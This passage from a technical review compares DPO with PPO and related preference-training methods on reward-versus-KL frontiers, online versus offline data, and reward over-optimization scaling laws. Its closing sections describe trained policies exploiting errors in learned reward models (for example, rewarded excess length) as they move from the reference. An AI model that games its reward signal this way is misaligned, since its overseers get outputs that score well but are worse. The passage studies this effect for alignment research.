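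Rafailov and colleagues tracked DPO's win rate on dialogue during training. It peaked fairly quickly and then declined slightly. In their discussion, they asked whether the decline was over-optimization, meaning a fall in true quality as training pushes a policy further from the reference, and how over-optimization would appear in a method with no separate reward model. They left both questions open. The dialogue curve isn't enough to settle them, because it plots win rate against training steps instead of distance from the reference, and win rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to distance, such as noise in GPT-4's judgements.

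## Did later frontier plots on sentiment, summarization and dialogue agree?

Later work supports the DPO paper's result on sentiment but doesn't extend it to summarization or dialogue. On movie reviews, a second research group also found DPO's frontier above PPO's. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* plotted reward against KL on the other two tasks, but it trained DPO online, so its plots don't test offline DPO. The papers behind these comparisons propose new methods and use DPO or PPO as a baseline, so their authors had less reason to get the best performance from either.

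### Sentiment

Three papers used the movie-review task again, each with GPT-2-large as the policy. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) extended DPO to other measures of divergence. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2024) changed DPO's loss to control KL token by token, and *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) proposed an alternative to DPO called EXO.

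| | Baselines | Reward on the vertical axis | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DPO and two versions of PPO | Score from SiEBERT, a public sentiment classifier | DPO: β = 0.1. PPO: penalty of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | DPO | Score from SiEBERT | β = 0.1 |
| Ji and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Log odds from a classifier trained on IMDb | β = 0.1 for both; PPO is the best of 15 tuning trials |

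Wang and colleagues came closest to a replication. They adapted the DPO paper's public code, and Eric Mitchell, one of its authors, answered questions about the setup. Their PPO, built on the trlx library, trained directly on the classifier's score. They tried the usual KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward so that the value function must also predict it, and a version that adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term instead. DPO got more reward than either version of PPO at the same KL divergence.

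This makes it less likely that a flaw in one PPO implementation explains the original gap. The DPO results are less independent, because any quirk in the original code would carry over. DPO was also run with only one value of β, so its curve presumably comes from checkpoints saved during training.

The main purpose of the paper was to replace reverse KL as the measure of distance from the reference. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference's responses. For a large class of these divergences, Wang and colleagues showed that the reward for which a policy π is optimal is

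r(x, y) = β f′(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels within each pair, as in DPO. Reverse KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u, whose derivative, log u + 1, gives the ordinary DPO loss.

DPO also beat both versions of PPO under the other divergences, including forward KL. With these divergences, PPO did better when the penalty was in the loss than when it was in the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to these penalties fluctuating more than the reverse KL penalty and being harder for the value function to predict. Both versions of PPO used the true reward, so the difference between their frontiers came from optimization alone.

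Zeng and colleagues did not plot PPO, but they showed that DPO's frontier could be improved. They tracked what they call sequential KL, which is the KL between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each position, summed over a given response. (It equals the realized KL when the policy's distribution comes first and the sum is averaged over the policy's own samples.) During DPO training, sequential KL grew much faster along the dispreferred responses than along the preferred ones.

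Zeng and colleagues' method subtracts a correction from the difference in log-ratios inside the DPO loss, equal to β times the gap in sequential forward KL between the dispreferred and the preferred response. One version includes this correction in full. The second multiplies it by a coefficient α and lets gradients flow only through the dispreferred response's part, so training directly restrains the KL that was growing fastest. Both versions achieved higher reward than DPO at low KL, and the second did better than the first. They settled on α = 0.5 because higher values made the reward harder to optimize.

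Like DPO, the new method trains offline and needs no reward model, but its loss could get more reward for the same KL. At least part of DPO's shortfall on this task therefore came from its loss rather than from training on fixed pairs.

### Does DPO fit the ideal policy in the wrong direction?

Ji and colleagues argue that DPO falls short for a systematic reason, which concerns a policy's distance from the ideal policy π* rather than from the reference. A policy's shortfall on the shared objective is β KL(π‖π*), so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from π*. PPO does this, though noisily. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO instead minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

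To show this, they extend DPO from two responses per prompt to K responses, all sampled from the reference policy. A reward model assigns each response a share proportional to exp(r/β). The policy assigns its own shares, proportional to π/π_ref. The extended DPO loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which is the average negative log of the policy's shares, weighted by the reward model's shares.

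Weighting samples from the reference by exp(r/β) turns them into samples from π*, provided there are enough of them. As K grows, the loss therefore approaches the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from π*, plus a constant, which equals KL(π*‖π) plus another constant. Ordinary DPO applies β to the policy's log-ratios instead of the reward, which changes which two distributions are compared but not the direction of the KL.

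If the network can represent π* exactly, the direction of the KL divergence doesn't matter, because both divergences are zero only at π*. But π* depends on the reward of the finished response, while a language model generates one token at a time. To match π*, the model would have to account for the rewards of all possible continuations at every token. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models of this kind can't represent every such distribution.

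When an exact match is impossible, the direction matters: forward KL mainly penalizes leaving out good responses, and reverse KL mainly penalizes producing bad ones. Suppose π* gives 49.5% of its probability to each of two good responses and 1% to a bad one. Suppose also that a very limited network has only two options:

| Option | Forward KL, KL(π*‖π) | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each response | 0.36 | 0.91 |
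| 98% on one good response, 1% on each of the others | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimizing forward KL selects the evenly spread policy, which produces the bad response a third of the time. Minimizing reverse KL selects the concentrated policy, which nearly always omits one of the good responses but scores higher on the shared objective.

EXO keeps the same two sets of shares but reverses the KL between them. With enough samples, its gradient points in the same direction as that of the shared objective. It still trains on responses from the reference policy, so it needs neither a value function nor new samples from the policy.

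Ji and colleagues tested EXO in two settings. In the first, EXO and DPO trained directly on preference pairs. In the second, PPO, EXO and the extended DPO all used a reward model fitted to the preferences. EXO had the highest true reward at a given KL in both settings, and its lead over DPO was large in the first.

The most informative result is that raising K from 4 to 8 made the extended DPO's frontier worse, while EXO's began to converge. If forward KL is the wrong target, more samples could make DPO worse by bringing its loss closer to that target. Ji and colleagues also compared the trained policies on individual prompts with an estimate of π* based on 256 reference samples per prompt. DPO gave too much probability to responses that the reference rarely generates, and EXO matched π* better on the common ones.

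The large gap on preference pairs is weaker support for the theory because the theorem holds as K goes to infinity, and a preference pair has K = 2. The vertical axis also differs from the one in the original experiment. It shows log odds, which keep rising as the classifier approaches certainty, so going from 99% to 99.9% positive adds 2.3 points. A policy can therefore keep gaining reward by writing increasingly emphatic reviews, whereas a score capped at 1 would level off.

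Ji and colleagues' discussion of the plot ranks EXO above the baselines but doesn't rank DPO against PPO. Their theory alone would favor PPO, because PPO minimizes the KL divergence in the right direction and DPO doesn't. Yet DPO beat PPO trained on the true reward in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. If the theory is right, optimization errors in those experiments must have hurt PPO more than the wrong direction hurt DPO.

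### Summarization and dialogue

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* introduced P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy and scales the update by the difference between their rewards. Any constant added to both rewards cancels, as in DPO, so P3O doesn't need a value function.

The summarization experiment used Reddit posts and a six-billion-parameter SFT model. The vertical axis showed the proxy reward from the same reward model that the methods trained on. The researchers measured reward and KL on 200 test prompts after every 500 gradient steps. DPO learned faster than P3O but had 25% more KL at the same reward.

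The plot labels this method "DPO", but the only DPO training that *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* describes is online. The current policy writes two new responses, and the same reward model that PPO uses gives them scores r₁ and r₂. The program marks the first as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), adds the pair to a buffer and trains on the buffer with the DPO loss. The 25% figure therefore compares two ways of updating a policy on online data and does not measure how much performance is lost by training offline.

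For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and policies with one and six billion parameters. They plotted P3O against PPO and, separately, against online DPO. P3O's frontier was higher in every case. They describe online DPO as able to reach a higher reward than PPO but as less KL-efficient. The checkpoints with the highest reward give some idea of the trade-off:

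| Dialogue policy | Proxy reward | Gain over SFT | KL (nats) | Gain per nat | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.195 | – | 0 | – | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 0.582 | 7.02 | 0.083 | 109 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 0.893 | 9.83 | 0.091 | 80 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 0.897 | 12.01 | 0.075 | 89 |

P3O and online DPO have almost the same reward, but online DPO has 22% more KL, so P3O is clearly more efficient here. PPO and online DPO are harder to rank because online DPO gained less reward per nat of KL than PPO but also moved further from the SFT model, where the ideal frontier is flatter.

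Which method is ahead at 12.01 nats depends on how PPO's curve would have continued. A straight line from the SFT model through PPO's checkpoint would reach a gain of 1.00, above online DPO's 0.90. A square-root curve through the same two points would reach only 0.76. The researchers found that straight lines fitted their summarization curves well, which favors PPO. But the checkpoint was PPO's highest-reward one, so the run didn't show that PPO could reach either gain.

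The researchers suggest that DPO might use more KL because of how it trains. PPO and P3O aim to improve the objective at every update, while DPO reduces a different measure of distance to the ideal policy, and its intermediate policies may gain less reward for the KL they use. This would affect a frontier made from training checkpoints even if the final policy were good. No experiment tested this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which the researchers chose to give PPO its best frontier and then reused for DPO and P3O.

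Some of the extra KL may also have reduced quality in ways the proxy reward didn't measure. Online DPO's responses received a higher proxy reward than P3O's in 49.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4 preferred them in only 45.4%.

The log-ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward doesn't seem to be a handicap in itself. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, built an online method on a token-level version of the same formula. Their model forecasts the reward still to come, minus future KL penalties, if the policy chooses token a after the text s:

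Q(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

V(s) has the same role as β log Z(x) in DPO. Training samples responses from the current policy and moves Q towards estimates of the return from them. Because Q contains the policy, fitting Q also updates the policy. Brown and colleagues proved that these updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that keeps the policy close to its previous version with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

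They compared the method with PPO on the same summarization and dialogue datasets, using one-billion-parameter policies. The method optimized the shared objective about as well as PPO with the same compute per update, and a language model judge rated its responses above PPO's. This suggests that DPO's log-ratio can work well in online training, but doesn't show how it would perform with a fixed dataset.

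### Offline DPO and PPO without a KL axis

Ji and colleagues did compare ordinary offline DPO with PPO on summarization and dialogue, but they reported win rates without KL. Their policies had 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT model and with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | Nominal penalty β | Summaries: against SFT | Summaries: against preferred | Dialogue: against SFT | Dialogue: against preferred |
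|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on preference pairs | 0.5 | 57% | 30.5% | 58% | 37% |
| Extended DPO, four scored SFT responses | 0.05 | 70% | 41% | 75.5% | 49% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 77% | 52% | 66.5% | 52% |

PPO beat ordinary DPO in all four columns, reversing the order that Rafailov and colleagues found on summarization. Each percentage comes from only 100 prompts, so the 8.5-point gap on dialogue against the SFT model could easily be chance, but the gaps of 20 points or more on summarization are much harder to explain that way.

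A more serious complication is that ordinary DPO may have stayed closer to the reference SFT model than PPO did, because its nominal penalty was five times as strong. The two kinds of DPO are hard to compare for the same reason. The extended version did better in every column, but it used a reward model and its penalty was one tenth as strong as ordinary DPO's.

Wang and colleagues got a different result on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended questions. Their DPO variants, trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, did as well as PPO or better. Those comparisons didn't match the policies' KLs either, so the disagreement could come from how far each policy had moved from the reference model as well as from how it was trained.

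## Does online training get more quality than offline training from the same KL?

DPO trains on fixed responses and PPO on fresh ones, but they also use different losses, so either difference could explain a gap between them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh responses by training policies with the same loss on either fixed or fresh responses. At equal KL, fresh responses generally gave better policies.

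This result is not obvious, because online training had no extra information about the gold model's preferences. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner acts in its environment and observes the true reward. In this study, a proxy model scored the online policy's responses, and the proxy had learned from the same preference labels that the offline policies trained on.

### How the comparison worked

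Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, in which users compare two chatbots' replies. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model on the human choices, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its preferences as the truth from then on. The gold model takes two responses together and predicts which is better, whereas a reward model scores each response separately.

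The policies had 770 million parameters. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned them on both the preferred and rejected responses from all four datasets. The reference policy therefore generated text similar to the offline training data, which should help offline training.

The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO. Let h be the quantity that DPO multiplies by β inside its loss: the log-ratio of policy to reference for the preferred response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. IPO minimizes

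(βh − 1/2)²

which is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises again beyond it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training tries to make the preferred response about 150 times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was under the reference. At β = 1 the target is only 0.5.

Offline policies trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For online training, the researchers first fitted a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model to those pairs. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers updated the policy with an IPO step on these newly labeled pairs.

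They estimated realized KL from one sampled response to each of 256 prompts. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was hard to beat because it had been trained online with the gold model instead of the proxy.

### Online training was ahead on all four datasets

As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell under both online and offline training. At a given KL, online policies generally won more often than offline policies, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference in best win rate was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

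Offline training had the lower frontier even though the tuning favored it. The offline results pool runs with three learning rates, three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and two training lengths (4,000 and 20,000 steps). Online training used one setting, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, β = 0.1 and 4,000 steps. Pooling more runs can raise a frontier but can't lower it, so the wider search could only help offline training.

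However, Tang and colleagues adapted the single online setting partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task, so online training benefited indirectly from that tuning on this task. They did no such tuning for the other three datasets.

### Do the fixed responses cover too little?

Online training uses many responses that are not in the original dataset, including ones typical of a policy that has already moved away from the reference. Offline training might do as well if it used the same responses.

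Tang and colleagues tested this by saving all the pairs that an online run generated, about 128,000 with the proxy's labels, and using them as a fixed dataset. Training a new policy on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the starting point, data and updates are the same. When they checked this, the training statistics matched to within about 0.1%. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again with several learning rates and values of β.

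The shuffled data improved little on ordinary offline training. Since the responses and labels were identical to those of the online run, neither a lack of coverage nor a difference between the proxy's labels and the gold model's can explain the gap by itself. The shuffled runs didn't keep the order of the online run. In an online run, each batch contains responses that the policy is likely to write at that moment, so if one update makes a bad kind of response more common, the next batches will probably include it and the proxy can rate it lower.

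This argument has a gap. The saved responses were sampled from the online policy as it changed during training, and a policy trained on those responses in shuffled order may change in different ways. Its training data can match the online run's coverage and still lack examples of its own mistakes.

With slightly shuffled data, the trade-off between KL and quality stayed close to that of online training, and it got worse only when the shuffling was substantial. Chat Arena was an exception, where even fully shuffled data brought offline training much closer to online training. But using such a dataset doesn't remove the need for online training, because making it requires an online run.

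### Better responses made worse training data

Another possible explanation is that the responses in public datasets are mediocre. To test this, the researchers sampled both responses in each pair from policies at the end of online training, which had high win rates, and labeled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on this data for 20,000 steps barely improved on the SFT policy, so using better responses did not solve the problem.

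IPO's theory doesn't predict such a poor result. With unlimited data, the loss has the exact optimum

π_ref(y|x) · exp(p(y)/β) / Z(x)

where p(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the policy that generated the dataset. This is the ideal policy for a reward equal to p(y). The derivation assumes, however, that the policy behind the dataset could have written any response at all. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory failed because a highly trained policy covers only a small part of the possible responses.

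For example, suppose the SFT policy often stops a summary mid-sentence and the strong policy never does. Pairs of the strong policy's summaries then include no unfinished ones, so no label penalizes stopping early. The new policy may learn only which of two polished summaries is slightly better, and still write unfinished ones.

Two more datasets helped to separate the quality of the responses from their closeness to the starting policy and from the contrast within each pair. The researchers again sampled responses from their own policies and had the gold model label them:

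| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, similar to two SFT samples | Hard to beat |
| SFT policy and online policy after 800 steps | Similar overall; which was better varied by dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | No clear benefit from the larger contrast |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Barely better than SFT |

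At least one response in each pair needed to be close to what the starting policy would write. Such pairs resemble the first batches of an online run, so training on them can at least produce a good first improvement. Contrast between the two responses didn't help when both were far from what the policy would write.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) emphasizes the quality of the preferred responses. It analyzes a version of DPO in which these stay fixed while the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. In this setup, DPO's gradient is almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so their quality limits how good the policy can become. This does not contradict Tang and colleagues' result, because their strong-policy dataset lacked responses from the current policy.

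### Ranking responses well is different from writing them

A DPO or IPO policy is also a classifier. Its log-ratios imply a preference between any two responses, which can be compared with the gold model's preference. The proxy preference models were better classifiers than the policies. Their accuracy on training pairs was about 70–90%, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on the responses that an online run generated, although their accuracy declined as the run went on. Part of this lead may arise because a preference model takes both responses as input together, while a policy evaluates each one separately.

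Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately offline policies classified preference pairs and how good their responses were. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they ranked slightly less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, which is about chance. Raising a policy's accuracy on the preference dataset is therefore unlikely to close the gap. The proxy's higher accuracy may still help online training, since the proxy labels the online policy's responses.

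The probability of the dataset's preferred responses also fell during training, most sharply in the offline runs. Offline policies could still become better classifiers because the probability of the rejected responses fell even more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it can fall without any response in the dataset becoming more likely.

None of the policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. If the gold preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal policy would rank every pair correctly. Online training did better than offline training here, but both were probably far from the ideal frontier.

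### A simpler loss and larger policies

Losses such as IPO and DPO depend on the difference between two responses, and the falling probabilities suggest that this can have odd effects offline. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with Best-of-2, which does supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response and ignores the rejected one.

With Best-of-2, online training remained ahead on two of the datasets, so the gap doesn't depend on a contrastive loss. On Chat Arena, the offline version was about as good as the online one and slightly better at high KL. Training on the shuffled data matched the online run over the range of KL that training reached, whereas with IPO it had mostly fallen short. Coverage may therefore explain most of the gap for Best-of-2, and the importance of data order depends on the loss.

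The gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers trained larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. On two of three datasets, the larger policies learned much more from shuffled online data, and their best results approached those of online training. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly, and the experiments can't show whether it would disappear with even larger policies. On Chat Arena, the 3-billion-parameter policies did about equally well online and offline.

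These comparisons across model sizes use each method's best results, not results at matched KL. Each size also had its own SFT policy, so a KL of 10 nats is measured from a different policy at each size.

### What follows for DPO and PPO

Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it isn't clear how to train it offline, and because its value function would have added another difference. They used IPO instead of DPO but expect similar results for both, since their earlier work found similar trade-offs between KL and quality for different contrastive losses.

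*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) provides some direct evidence for DPO. It plots gold reward against KL for successive rounds of DPO with online data. Each round raised the frontier, which ended up above offline DPO's. But the online rounds also added new preference labels, so the effect of fresh responses can't be separated from the effect of new label information. Tang and colleagues' design avoids this problem because every label derives from the same original pairs.

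Extending that result to PPO requires comparing PPO with a contrastive loss when both train online. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on Reddit summaries, using 410-million-parameter policies and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model that labeled the preference data and judged the results. PPO did better than online DPO when every update used fresh samples. Together, the two results suggest that well-run PPO should beat offline DPO at equal KL on summarization.

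That is an inference across two studies with different models, losses and measures of distance. It also conflicts with the sentiment experiments, where offline DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward. Clean labels and responses close to the reference can't fully explain this, because Tang and colleagues' offline runs had both advantages and still did worse than their online runs. The sentiment task may simply have been easier to learn from fixed pairs, or its PPO runs may have been poorly optimized. The DeepMind study provides no evidence about how often training a value function causes PPO to fall short, because online IPO doesn't train one.

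It's also unclear how far the result generalizes. The researchers evaluated policies only on prompts from the training data. The models were T5s with at most 11 billion parameters, well below the state of the art even in 2024. And the gold model's preferences may be easier for another T5 model to learn than people's preferences.

### How fresh do the responses need to be?

Training can fall between fully offline and fully online. The policy generates a large batch of responses, trains on them for a while and then generates new ones. This is more efficient than fully online training because generation and training can run in parallel on separate hardware.

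Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of such delays. The policy generated enough responses for N updates at once, with N between 1 and 64, and then trained on all of them before generating more. At N = 64, a run of 256 updates has only four rounds of generation. PPO's final win rate fell as N increased, although it was similar for N = 1 and N = 2.

However, the PPO runs for every N fell on roughly the same curve of win rate against distance from the SFT policy. Stale responses slowed the policy's progress along this frontier but did not lower it. Comparing the runs after a fixed number of updates would have wrongly suggested that fresh data give more quality for the same KL, because the policies trained on fresh data had moved further from the SFT policy.

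Noukhovitch and colleagues approximated KL on the horizontal axis with the SFT model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which rises as the summaries become less probable under the SFT model. Unlike KL, perplexity doesn't depend on how probable the summaries are under the policy, so a policy that always gave the same very ordinary summary could have low perplexity but a high KL.

Differences in data staleness and loss could explain why this result and the shuffling experiment seem to conflict. Even at N = 64, the responses came from a fairly recent version of the policy, while full shuffling mixed responses from an entire 4,000-step run. Small amounts of shuffling also did no harm at equal KL. The experiments used different losses, and Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the loss affects how well a method tolerates stale data. Of the losses they tested, online DPO was the most robust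 and the only one to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Larger policies trained with online DPO were even more robust.

Other ways of saving computation increased KL. When the researchers made two or three updates on each batch, the 410-million and one-billion-parameter policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of generated samples, but they needed more KL to reach any given win rate. When the researchers generated four responses and trained only on the best and the worst, they reached the same win rate in about half the time, but again at a higher KL.

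### Semi-online DPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same range with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their semi-online DPO updates the model that generates the responses only every 5, 10 or 100 training steps. They compared it with offline DPO, fully online DPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to a prompt instead of training a value function.

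The researchers trained separate models for two tasks. One was mathematics, where a program checked the answers. The other was following the kinds of instructions that people give to chatbots, where an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. GPT-4o judged the instruction-following results below, on two public benchmarks:

| Method | New generator every | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard score |
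|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 steps | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 step | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model but scored well below the other methods. On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On instruction following, however, training was too unstable with 100 steps between updates, and with 10 steps the model scored seven points below online DPO on ArenaHard, although an older GPT-4 judge rated the two similarly. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on both tasks, so with fresh responses the choice of loss mattered much less than the choice between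 offline and online training.

Lanchantin and colleagues didn't report realized KL, so the table compares only quality. There are signs that the online models moved further from the starting model, since instruction-following responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training, and each extra token can add to the KL. The researchers kept the checkpoint from each run with the best length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts. This is therefore closest to comparing the peaks of two frontiers, where Tang and colleagues also found online training ahead.

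The nominal penalties don't settle the question, even on instruction following, where all the DPO runs used β = 0.01 and a fixed reference, because GRPO's coefficient was 0.001. On mathematics, the DPO runs also differed in their reference model, which was updated during semi-online and online training but kept fixed for offline DPO. With a moving reference, the loss only discourages distance from a recent version of the policy, so a policy could stay within 2 nats of each successive reference and still end up much more than 2 nats from the original.

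### Updating the reference can matter as much as updating the data

Updating the reference model during training can by itself improve DPO considerably. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tests this on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, using responses that the model generated. DPO scored 50 with a frozen reference, 68 when the reference was replaced every 2,000 steps, and 73 when it was replaced every 200 steps. The last score was only two points below that of SimPO, a similar method without a reference model.

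The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is proportional to σ(−βh). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when h is zero. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.007 when h reaches 50, and the pair contributes almost nothing. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets h to zero, and learning resumes. Some of offline DPO's deficit on mathematics in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues could therefore come from its frozen reference rather than its old responses. The frozen reference can't explain the deficit on instruction following, because every DPO run there kept its reference fixed.

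Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, closed the gap without any fresh responses by making two changes to offline training. They regularly replaced the reference with the policy from the previous step, and they limited each token's policy-to-reference probability ratio to 0.22–4.48 before computing the loss. They derived both changes from prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities.

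The experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained to follow instructions with DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from individual good and bad responses instead of pairs. After training on the same number of examples, the ordinary online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the reference replaced and the ratios limited, the offline versions did about as well as the online ones. Replacing the reference accounted for most of the improvement, but it wasn't enough on its own.

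This is the best evidence against the view that high quality requires fresh samples. However, the fixed responses must already be reasonably probable under the starting model, which fits the DeepMind results. When Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of the data that was least probable under the starting model, the results were significantly worse. They also stress that their method won't work on every offline dataset.

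Their main comparisons use win rates rather than reward at equal KL. With a moving reference, the offline policies may have matched the online ones by moving further from the starting model. If so, online training would still give more reward at the same KL.

Old samples are also proving less of a problem than they once seemed on tasks with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues applied their changes to GRPO on mathematics and generated responses 64 times less often, with no loss of accuracy. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues traced GRPO's trouble with stale data to a few responses that dominate the update because the current policy gives them a much higher probability than the policy that generated them did. They kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old by lowering the learning rate when this happens and using a baseline that reduces noise. In *LLMs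 Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple method designed for older samples equaled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. Checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, so these results are weaker evidence about RLHF.

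## What happens to DPO's quality as its KL grows?

As DPO moves a policy away from the reference, response quality first rises and then falls. PPO-based RLHF has the same problem, usually because the policy exploits errors in a learned reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and the original DPO paper left open whether DPO over-optimizes too.

### The curve for RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for PPO and best-of-N. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They wrote the results in terms of d = √KL. For PPO, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy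 closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measured curve. This β is not the penalty coefficient in the training objective, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

If the fitted β were zero, gold reward would grow in proportion to √KL, as the ideal frontier does for normally distributed rewards. The second term is the cost of over-optimization, and it eventually outgrows the first. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

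KL = e^(2(α/β − 1))

and the gain there is βd. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Lowering the fitted β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20.1 nats and raises it to 1.79.

The curve is fairly flat near the peak. Whatever the constants, a policy with twice the KL of the peak keeps 92% of the peak gain, one with four times the KL keeps 61%, and one with 7.4 times the KL is no better than the policy it started from.

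Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Larger proxies therefore let the policy move further before its quality fell. More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. The bound of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the useful KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The formula is an empirical fit, and it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried forms with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

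Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but past a certain length, extra length stops helping while the proxy keeps rewarding it. Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores would partly select for noise, which would slow the growth of gold reward but never reverse it.

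Adding a KL penalty didn't improve PPO's frontier. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as early stopping would. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on PPO's other settings.

They also warn against using KL to compare how much optimization two methods have done. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve and to over-optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, and PPO reached the higher gold reward. A reward–KL plot can show which method gets more reward from a given KL, but equal KL doesn't mean both methods are equally close to their peaks.

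### The same shape without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related offline methods, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend on the same difference in log-ratios, h. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βh), which is zero once βh reaches 1.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries with seven values of β for each method and size. Each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

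For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. A win rate from 256 posts has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the evidence is the pattern across many runs and checkpoints. The researchers found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

Runs with loose constraints reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs. After that, KL kept rising while quality declined. The decline began before the policy had trained on most of the pairs even once, so repeated training on the same examples can't be the cause.

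Model size and the choice of loss both affected how quality changed as KL grew. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models at the same β, performed worse, and began to over-optimize almost immediately. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β and was less prone to over-optimization. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no decline in quality.

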